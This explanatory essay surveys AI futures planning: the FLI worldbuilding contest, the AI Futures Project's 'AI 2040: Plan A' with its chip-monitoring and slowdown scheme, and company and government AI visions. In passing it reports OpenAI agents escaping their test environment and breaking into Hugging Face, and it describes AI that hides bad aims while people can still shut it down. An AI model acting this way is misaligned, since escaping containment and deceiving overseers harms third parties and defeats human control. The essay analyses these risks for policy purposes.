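In 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* asked teams to imagine a good world with AGI in detail. Worldbuilding means inventing a coherent fictional world, as novelists and screenwriters do for their stories. The 144 teams, from 44 countries, competed for up to $100,000 in prizes.

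Each team had to describe the year 2045 and explain how the world got there. Its timeline was supposed to contain two events and one statistic for every year from 2022. The team also wrote two stories about a day in someone's life, answered a set of questions and made an artwork, video or piece of music. The worlds had to be believable and consistent, but they didn't have to be the most probable ones. This is close to backcasting, because the teams knew the ending and had to find a path to it. A yearly timeline makes it harder to jump from today's problems to a world that has solved them.

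The contest rules required every entry to describe a world where AGI had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. The winners gave different answers about who should govern. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) announced a second prize for a Cambridge team that settled on one central AGI system. Another winning team relied on new methods that helped people coordinate.

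One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called the rules dangerously misleading because they excluded rapid self-improvement by AI and any great upheaval in how countries are governed. This objection is important if people use these worlds for planning, though the organisers could fairly answer that worldbuilding is not prediction. A team could describe how humanity kept control of AGI, but could not conclude that it had found no believable way to do so, which would be an important result in Robinson's method. One finalist later published an appendix of doubts and frightening possibilities left out of the original entry, roughly what a premortem would have produced.

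The Future of Life Institute's later projects devote more space to bad outcomes. It made a podcast about the eight winning worlds, and in 2025 it listed a course that teaches worldbuilding and backcasting for people writing their own 2035 scenarios. *Tomorrow's AI*, which it released in August 2025, presents 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. The institute hoped the contest would inspire real initiatives to steer technology, but it published counts of teams, countries and finalists, which measure interest in the contest and are weak evidence of its influence.

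### Openness in AI

A more recent exercise dealt with the disputed policy of openness in AI. Developers who follow it release parts of their systems, such as the code, the training data or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so that others can study and adapt them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about how to do this responsibly. Seventy-five people registered, about 55 percent from academia, 20 percent from civil society, 15 percent from industry and 9 percent from government.

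After a day of talks, the participants spent a second day in mixed groups of seven to nine. They first imagined the world they wanted in ten years and worked backwards to the kinds of openness it would need. They then proposed actions and finally listed research questions. The organisers did not ask for consensus, because pressure to agree can silence minorities.

The visions turned out to be similar anyway. People wanted shared prosperity, democratic control, personal autonomy and a healthy environment, with AI as a common resource. The disagreements appeared when they moved from visions to actions:

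- Some treated openness as valuable in itself, while others valued it only as a way to reach goals such as equality.
- Some wanted more open models and data, while others put more weight on whether people had the skills and support to use them.
- Some wanted openness to be compulsory, while others would make exceptions, for example to protect marginalised communities.
- Some thought openness would spread power by itself, while others thought this depended on who built and governed the systems.

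Some of the proposed actions were hard to reconcile. One would protect open developers from legal liability, and another would hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. A government that read only the shared vision would not have known it faced this choice.

The workshop therefore did one part of backcasting well, by showing where people disagree about a goal, but did much less of the rest. The published agenda covers eight areas, from funding to governance, but does not put the actions in order or set deadlines for them. A government would still have to choose between the competing proposals and test whether they were feasible.

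### Who is in the room?

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lived mostly in the United States and did not represent the worldwide community. More than half came from universities, and the organisers found them through invitations and nominations. Such a group may see problems that companies overlook, but it can't show what the public wants. The researchers recommend recruiting more people from low- and middle-income countries and using large surveys to measure how widely others share these views.

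Inviting more people doesn't guarantee them influence. In the Dutch meat project, consumer and environmental groups attended meetings, but the project team made only limited use of their comments because it was more concerned with winning their support. The companies that helped fund the project could also speak privately with its manager. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, reports that a key difference between current approaches is how prominent a role they give outside participants.

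This creates a conflict, because the Dutch projects seemed to achieve more when powerful participants had influence and everyone worked toward one vision. Practitioners could separate the two tasks by having a broad group set the criteria and identify what it would not accept, then having the organisations with money and authority work out the steps. The broad group would need a chance to reject the result, or the powerful participants could quietly replace its goals with their own.

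### Agreement through vagueness

People can agree on a vision because they interpret it differently. For example, if sharing AI income "broadly" means only that the poorest 90 percent should gain as a group, the imaginary country doesn't need to do anything, because their income rises from 57 to 87 units anyway. If it means that their share of income must not fall, the public has to own about a third of the country's capital. A business association and a trade union could both support the goal and then disagree about the laws needed to meet it.

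Robinson turns objectives into targets before building the scenario. This exposes disagreement early, but it may end cooperation, and a number can give false precision to something like dignity or autonomy. The openness workshop instead let people propose actions and recorded the conflicts between them. The workshop's approach is probably better when a group is still learning what it disagrees about, and Robinson's is better when a government is about to spend money. Vague wording can still be useful for a while if it keeps opponents talking and nobody mistakes it for a decision.

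### Do these exercises change decisions?

Most evaluations describe what participants produced or learned, and few follow them long enough to see what they did afterwards. Even then, it is difficult to separate the effect of an exercise from other influences, as with the Welsh motorway. An agency could get better evidence by recording its budget and preferred policies before the exercise, then comparing them with what it chose a year later. If several similar agencies took part, some could start a year after the others and serve as a comparison.

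Practitioners who want results try to build follow-up into the exercise. Quist makes it a separate stage, in which participants adopt an agenda and find people to carry it out. Follow-up matters most when the planners lack power. The region of Zealand, for instance, had no significant formal authority over energy planning, so towns, utilities and national agencies would have had to carry out its plan.

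AI planners may also have much less time than the Dutch programme, which had reached only niches after ten years. In the income example, a smooth path to 2040 is of little use if AI takes over most work in 2031. A finance ministry could start with the steps that don't depend on the date, such as working out how to value private AI companies and drafting the emergency tax. Both would need only a few officials, and the ministry could begin them before voters decide whether they want a public fund.

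## What does a fully worked-out positive plan look like?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes through every year from 2027 to 2040, whereas most plans for AI list a few policies and leave readers to imagine how they would work together. The plan runs to 90 pages and has six authors, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers (Hamamoto, 2026). Thomas Larsen led the work, and many of the main ideas came from the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Over a dozen supplements cover subjects such as inspections, secret AI projects and economic growth.

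The plan follows the group's forecast AI 2027, published in April 2025. In that story, AI companies automate their own research in 2027, and recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence within the year. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as it had expected. That is a decent result for such a bold forecast, but it is weak evidence of how well the group can predict treaties and elections.

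### The rules of the exercise

The authors call their method scenario scrutiny. The planner writes down what would plausibly happen next, then what would follow from that, and looks for the point where the story stops making sense. In an August 2026 podcast for Lawfare, Kokotajlo said that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody spells out in detail what they would involve.

Kokotajlo took inspiration from military war games. Testing a plan this way only helps if the planners are willing to believe an unwelcome result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played out their attack, and the one playing the Americans placed the US fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

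Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its main rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the United States has unusual foresight and makes only good decisions, while other countries behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. The exercise can therefore show whether a good American policy would work despite opposition from rivals, but not that an American government would adopt one. One Astral Codex Ten reader found the assumption about the United States so far-fetched that the smaller problems hardly mattered.

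The AI policy commentator Séb Krier objects to the scenario format itself. He thinks that scenarios blur what will happen with what should happen, and that a lot of detail makes a story seem more coherent than it is. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project admits that it would have liked to separate the two more clearly. But it says that coherence was hard to achieve, because ideas that looked good separately often contradicted each other in the same story. Exposing these contradictions is an advantage of a scenario over a list of policies, though it doesn't make the scenario any more likely to come true.

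### How five threats shape the goal

Kokotajlo ranks the dangers of building superintelligence, and each of the plan's main features answers at least one of them:

| Threat, most serious first | What the plan does about it |
|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | Slows development, so that researchers have years to make AI trustworthy |
| A few people gain enormous power | Makes AI research public and lets companies in many countries catch up |
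| A world war | Lets the US and China check on each other and leaves neither far ahead |
| Mass unemployment | Gives people a share of the income from AI |
| Terrorists with biological weapons | Confines fast-growing AI-driven industry to closely monitored zones |

A planner who cared only about the first threat might let one careful government build superintelligence alone and take as long as it liked, but that would make the second and third threats worse. A planner who cared only about concentrated power might publish everything, including the trained models, but terrorists could then use them. The plan's compromise is to publish the methods used to train AI but, as Krier points out, ban the open release of models' weights.

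They sum up the goal in four principles. The world should buy time, make AI research transparent, spread access to AI widely, and keep progress reversible in case the arrangement breaks down.

### A deal in 2029

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028, AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the US military budget. Without intervention, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. In 2029, the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, and China accepts.

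Much of the work went into making that acceptance believable. China's leaders have many of the same worries as America's, including mass unemployment and AI that nobody can control. They are also losing the race, and an enforced tie is better for them than an American victory, after which the United States might use superintelligence against them.

The first year's measures are crude but easy to check. Companies declare their large purchases and sales of AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. All new training stops, although people can go on using existing models. Most other countries join by the end of the year. Each government regulates its own companies while the others monitor it, so there is no world regulator.

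### Finding the chips

The plan controls AI through chips because they are far easier to find than software. A few companies design the most advanced chips, a handful of factories make them, and those factories need machines from a single Dutch supplier. Most of the chips end up in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

In the scenario, governments first ask companies to declare their computing power if they have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Within a year, governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. They cannot trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or the owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal half of the missing computing power, and governments offer cash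 and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

According to Alexander's launch-day account, governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the version Hamamoto checked in October, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. That would still be 2.8 million H100s, if 2,800 are 0.001 percent of the total. But the authors expect the world to have the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, when the same hidden stock would be only about 0.005 percent of the total. A secret project would fall further behind every year unless it could also make or steal new chips.

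In their 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with what AI companies already spend, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### A shared ceiling, and a way back

Research starts again in 2030 under a shared limit on how capable AI may become. The United States and China raise the limit together, and the resulting models are available around the world. Some data centres only answer customers' requests, and these stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between their chips make training a new model there very inefficient. Training and research take place in other centres, which publish nearly everything they do.

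Kokotajlo gives several reasons for this openness. Outside scientists can find dangerous mistakes, and competitors can report companies that break the rules. Openness also makes it much harder to build a chatbot that secretly promotes its owner's favourite politician. Companies learn each other's methods, so the leaders gradually lose their advantage.

The slowdown creates its own danger because the world keeps building computers in the meantime. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 times as much computing power would make AI research about 3 times faster, and 100 times as much would make it about 10 times faster. If the deal collapsed after a hundredfold increase, a final race to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the increase might take about five weeks.

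The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction". New data centres have switches that let either America or China destroy them. In case someone tampers with the switches, America puts its new centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, the owners would destroy their own machines before the rival could take them, leaving the world with roughly the computing power it had in 2029. Kokotajlo considers this a safety mechanism and thinks the plan could work without it, though at greater risk.

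However, the switches can't destroy knowledge. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario pointed out that nobody can undo research transparency, which is awkward for a plan in which reversibility matters. The plan reduces the problem by favouring progress from larger computers over progress from new algorithms. Even so, a secret project could use every method the open projects published.

### The pause in 2035

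By 2035, AI matches or beats top human experts in every field, and the two countries stop making it more capable. The plan relies on keeping this AI in secure, closely supervised data centres until researchers can show that it is trustworthy.

Very large numbers of AI systems then work on alignment and many of the world's other problems. Meanwhile, people debate what values future AI should have, and whether it should follow governments, the general will of humanity or its own search for moral truth. This is a version of Ord's long reflection that lasts five years in the scenario instead of thousands, although the deal allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

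### Income without work

The economy can keep growing while AI's abilities are paused. The authors expect output to grow by about 50 percent in 2032, and governments later agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. An economy that doubled every year would reach 32 times its original size in five years. At a more ordinary 3 percent a year, that would take about 117 years.

Most people lose their jobs. Rodriguez and Cox put the share of Americans in paid work at 8 percent by 2036–37, while Hamamoto found employment falling from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. The figures conflict, perhaps because the authors revised the scenario or measured employment in different ways. Either way, wages can no longer support most households.

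The government replaces them with a citizen's dividend, paid from fees for permits to use computing power and robots. The amounts also differ between accounts:

| Year | Astral Codex Ten, July 2026 | Hamamoto, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | | $45,000 |
| 2033 | $25,000 | |
| 2035 | $1.6 million | About $1 million |
| 2040 | | $10 million |

Krier's critique, written within days of publication, also gives $1 million for 2035, so that is probably the better figure. The amounts account for falling prices, but they are still misleading for some purchases, because automation makes goods and services cheaper while land becomes more expensive, since nobody can produce more of it.

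People outside the United States receive far less, on average about $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The American payment is about 38 times as large at first and 111 times as large by 2035. The authors call this a concession to political reality, not a fair division. Other countries seem unlikely to accept it for long, especially if AI has also replaced their workers.

The dividend might help preserve the deal, since voters who lived on the money would have a reason to defend it. But they would also depend on the data centres that the two governments had promised to destroy in a crisis. That dependence might discourage both sides from starting a crisis, but it would also make a collapse of the deal much more painful for ordinary people.

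### The handover

Around 2040, people begin to trust AI with power that is hard to take back. Alexander describes giving "sovereignty" to AI systems while humans keep control of everyday policy. A president would still decide on taxes and schools, for example, but an AI system in charge of the nuclear weapons would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The purpose is to protect the world from humans who might break the deal or start a war.

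In the scenario, work on superintelligence resumes soon afterwards. Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the story. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should wait that long.

The plan departs most clearly from its own principle of reversibility when AI systems take over so many institutions that humans can no longer shut them all down. It allows this on the assumption that alignment will be a reliable science by then. If that science contained an undetected mistake, the handover would make it permanent.

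### Why not go more slowly?

Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take more than a few months because some failures stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. For example, an AI system with bad aims might behave well while people can still switch it off. Researchers may also have to stop several times and retrain a system from scratch.

Alexander thinks going too slowly is also dangerous, mainly because the deal might not last. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

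The authors see about a 50 percent chance that their deal, which starts in 2029, would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. If the risk stayed constant after those 11 years, the chance of failure would be 75 percent over 22 years and about 96 percent over 50.

Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. A government that hid 1 or 2 percent of its chips could use them to train a dangerous military AI. According to Alexander, the authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win in this scenario below 10 percent. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that its authors had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

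Training is getting cheaper, which makes any moratorium harder to enforce over time and also limits how long this deal could work. Alexander adds that other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulate while the world waits for AI that might help prevent them.

These arguments support a delay of a decade or two if alignment takes about that long. If it takes 50 years, the deal would probably fail before the research succeeded, and the plan includes no good way to handle this.

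### The alternatives and their odds

The authors compare Plan A with several other choices that a US president might make in 2029. The estimates of outcomes in this table come from one of them, Eli Lifland, and the last column gives the range across five authors, as Hamamoto reports them:

| Plan | What the US does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
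|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and uses the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to use some of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

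Plan S, an indefinite halt, is missing because Lifland did not estimate its results. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. In an earlier analysis, Lifland's coauthor Greenblatt (2025) reached the same basic ranking and put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under the most cooperative plan and 75 percent if almost nobody made an effort.

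In their interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox put the odds of Plan A or something like it slightly higher, at 5 to 20 percent. Soon after publication, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He thought governments were more likely to act because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

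Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". His co-authors' estimates of the chance of AI takeover under Plan A range from 19 to 30 percent. Kokotajlo's figure may be lower because he was imagining a version of the plan that governments carry out well.

Advocates can also use Lifland's numbers to decide what to work on. Suppose a campaign makes Plan A 10 percentage points more likely and Plan D 10 points less likely. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.10 × (72 − 25) = 4.7 points. Moving the same 10 points from Plan D to Plan C+, domestic regulation, adds only 2 points. But campaigning for domestic regulation does more good if winning support for it is more than about 2.4 times as easy as winning support for Plan A.

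### Is it central planning?

Krier calls the result an "administrative utopia" in which a small elite decides what scientists may research and how many computers and robots the world may have. He thinks the authors worry too much about companies and too little about governments, which have committed most of history's worst abuses. Inspectors might catch a country that breaks the deal, but the same surveillance could help a government control its own people. He would rather let societies work things out by trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons.

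The authors reply that nobody would be in charge of the whole system. Private companies would still develop AI, more of them would reach the frontier, and the public could see the evidence behind every ban. Where possible, governments would set an overall limit and let companies trade permits under it. The authors also think their plan allows more trial and error than a race does, because people would have ten years to learn from mistakes instead of a few months.

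They point out that the US president can already take control of companies' production under the Defense Production Act or cut their revenue with export controls. In a later comment under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of them conceded that the plan involves governments more than they are involved today, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse the power.

The reply about trial and error is convincing if superintelligence is close. The reply about state power is weaker, because people who can see an abuse may not be able to stop it. American courts and voters might act on what they learned from published research, but Chinese citizens would have much less chance to do so. Krier doubts that the authors have thought enough about how the Chinese state works.

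Krier also rejects the economics. A machine that can do a task in a test still has to become reliable, legal and useful inside organisations before it replaces workers, and he thinks the authors skip over those steps too quickly in their model. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute likewise compared 50 percent growth in one year to science fantasy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), agrees that the authors are too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower. That seems right for inspections and the shared ceiling. Slower growth would make the dividend smaller, but more people would still have wages.

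### Would the government take over the companies?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement wondered why the scenario never considers the simpler response of a government takeover of AI companies. If AI is the main issue in the 2028 election and voters dislike these companies, the reader argued, a candidate could promise to take them over. The reader noted that the United States once banned alcohol, so drastic measures are possible, and doubted that a government convinced of the danger of superintelligence would leave it under private control.

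The authors say they don't propose nationalisation and don't consider it the best response, but the reader was asking what politicians would do. Kokotajlo's argument for spreading AI across several countries answers that question better. If all the leading companies are American, one decision in Washington could put every advanced system under the president's control. If companies elsewhere have caught up, the same decision does less damage. But this protection would take years to develop, and the temptation to nationalise would be greatest at the start, when the leading companies are still American.

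### Would a longer halt be safer?

Plan S is a moratorium that also bans research into better algorithms. Supporters of a longer halt often think that any AI capable of solving the hardest parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. They think Plan A's pause comes too late, after companies have built millions of systems as capable as the best human experts.

The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and say it might be better than their own Plan A. It is simpler, so inexperienced regulators would have fewer ways to get it wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a complete halt to break down within a decade or two. Another race would then begin, and researchers would have learned less about alignment because they would not have had more advanced systems to study.

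The authors give Plan A only about even odds of lasting until 2040 undamaged, which weakens this argument. If both deals failed, the world under Plan A would have more safety research, but also far more capable AI and widely published methods for building it. Plan A is the better choice only if the extra safety research outweighs the extra danger, which depends on how hard alignment is and whether the destruction switches work.

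### Could the two countries agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger doesn't settle a dispute over power. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who inspects military facilities and who gets the profits. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American methods and time to catch up, but the United States would find those concessions the hardest to accept. China would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment.

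The scenario includes a bargain in which the United States gets 35 percent of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20 percent and everyone else shares 45 percent. But Krier notes that the scenario doesn't cover what happens to Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made. And one commenter suggested that China could sign the deal, continue a secret project and benefit because America had slowed down.

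The authors answer that the alternative is terrible for China, and that its leaders will see this more clearly as American AI improves. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement he has in mind to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. They spied on each other and had recently been hostile, but their officials worked together constantly because they had a common enemy. The comparison is useful as long as both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy. If either government mainly fears the other, Friedman's objection still applies.

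Kokotajlo also takes seriously a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks that talking so much about a race with China reinforces the idea that somebody can win it. The plan uses that language because policymakers in Washington already do. This may make them more willing to consider the plan, but it also makes the concessions in its deal look like defeats.

### Who decides what is safe?

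Inspectors can count chips, but some questions require judgment. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone must decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project, and whether a company's argument that its new model is safe is sound or just convenient. Better evidence won't help much if the people deciding have reasons to explain it away.

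*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, makes a related complaint. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing, but it contains no procedure for deciding what to allow. Suppose Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American regulators don't. The deal has no court or voting rule to settle the disagreement, so the side with more to lose if the deal collapsed might have to give in.

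One of the AI Futures Project's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately left countries to handle disputes case by case. The author thought even this loose arrangement would be a big improvement on today, and invited critics to suggest a better one. An improvement is plausible, because open research would at least give both governments the same facts. But a shared ceiling requires repeated decisions about when to raise it, so the lack of a procedure for settling disputes affects the centre of the plan. The handover in 2040 also needs a procedure, because somebody has to declare that alignment is solved.

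### What has happened since July

Within a month, the authors had changed their minds about the order of events. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens inside the United States until the deal with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, says it may be better to regulate American companies first and then seek an agreement. Regulating them would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods.

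The group suggests four possible measures:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models
- a rule that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a rule that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a limit on the risk that each company may create, with outside experts making the estimates

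As an example of the last measure, it gives a limit of about 1 percent a month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 42 percent. The authors admit that this is enormous by aviation standards, and compare it with the 75 percent risk they assume for a race at full speed.

Kokotajlo presented a similar proposal to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and that the government should cut this share to around 10 percent. By his rule of thumb, this fivefold cut would make research a little over twice as slow, so one year of very rapid progress would take about two years, compared with the six years Lifland expects under Plan A.

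Neither government has adopted the plan, and an invitation to testify falls well short of support. But others have backed some smaller steps toward it. After more than 1,000 AI employees called for tools to slow development, the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also welcomed the plan as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to make their systems safe.

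The authors' own assumptions make preparation urgent. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, so work would have to begin by 2028 for a deal in 2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the president in the scenario has made China an offer.

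## How do AI companies and governments combine promises with warnings?

Most recent documents on AI from AI companies and governments contain both a promise and a warning, and they are usually shorter than AI 2040. To compare them, it helps to ask what good the writers promise, what danger they name, what condition connects the two, and who decides. The condition matters most, because an executive can believe that AI will cure cancer and that it might cause a catastrophe without doing anything differently. A commitment to train the next model only after outside experts approve the current one could stop a company from proceeding.

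### Anthropic: from cures to speed limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began with AI's promise in his 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace. He imagined AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre that would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. People might eliminate most cancers and infectious diseases and live twice as long. Amodei was less confident about politics, since he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. His vision therefore depended on democracies taking the lead in AI together. He proposed that they keep advanced chips from their adversaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined them.

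That essay described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. Amodei explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he wrote it that way to give people "something inspiring to fight for". The new essay, published in January, covered the risks themselves, including AI systems that escape human control, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, governments or companies that use it to seize power, and mass unemployment. Amodei still thought it unrealistic to stop AI or slow it down substantially, because other developers would carry on. He recommended better training methods, research into what happens inside models, transparency laws and controls on chip exports. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

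By June, Amodei wanted more than transparency. He called for compulsory tests and audits of the most advanced models, and for the government to block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposals, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

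In September, Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He also thought extra time had become more useful. Slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but current models are capable enough for researchers to see what can go wrong.

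*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, late November 2026) turns this into an outline for a law. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government control the overall pace. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

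Anthropic has voluntarily postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on capabilities. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require, which suggests how little a company thinks it can risk doing alone. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

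Amodei has made nearly the same promise since 2024, but he has changed the condition he attaches to it. He first said that democracies had to win, then that companies had to be careful, and now that the leading companies also have to slow down.

### OpenAI: from takeoff to a ceiling

Sam Altman took a more cheerful view in his 2025 essay The Gentle Singularity. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes his claim that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that this felt less weird than it should. Altman expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that AI might pursue the wrong aims, much as social media feeds keep people scrolling when they would rather stop. His optimism depended on developers first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap and spreading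 it widely enough that no person, company or country controlled too much of it. Society would set the outer limits, but Altman did not explain how.

In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how far it surpasses people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their two principles. AI companies would agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

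Companies can share a limit only if they measure capability in the same way. The week before, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested using perplexity, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model calculates how likely that word was to come next. If three words in a row had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is

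(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

This is the same score the model would get by choosing at random among four words each time. A lower score is better.

Two companies can use perplexity to compare their models on the same text, but it is much less useful for comparing AI with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, although the models were far worse at most jobs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in December that perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

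### Microsoft: superintelligence with less freedom

Microsoft offered a different vision in November 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's superintelligence team, wants to build a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people. In his essay on the idea, Suleyman favored AI that far surpasses people at particular problems, such as diagnosing diseases or developing cleaner energy, and rejected an unlimited, highly autonomous system.

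Altman and Brockman would let AI become more capable as safeguards improve. Suleyman would build some of the limits into the design, giving up generality and autonomy to make the system easier to control. His approach resembles the proposals for tool AI and shares their commercial weakness, because customers may prefer a competitor's more autonomous agents. Suleyman welcomed outside oversight, but Microsoft would still decide how much autonomy to give up unless a government required it to give up more.

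### Lists, evidence and a compact

In 2024, an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published ten benefits of AI, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress and better healthcare. The risks include cyberattacks, concentrated power and a race in which developers neglect safety. The priorities include clearer liability rules and limits on the most dangerous uses.

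The OECD lists lower inequality as a possible benefit of AI and higher inequality as a possible risk. The outcome depends on policies such as taxation and on who owns the technology, but the OECD's three separate lists can't show that connection. In 2025, the OECD also launched a reporting system for a G7 code of conduct. AI companies describe in one report how they manage risks and how their work benefits society, but the system is voluntary and no model's release depends on the answers.

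The International AI Safety Report has a narrower purpose. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can manage them. They do not recommend policies or attempt a full assessment of the benefits. This makes it easier for countries with different goals to accept the same evidence, but ministers have to look elsewhere to judge whether a particular benefit justifies a particular risk.

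The UK government is proposing something closer to a decision. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that governments should make the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham hopes the G20 will agree on in 2027. It has four parts:

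- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
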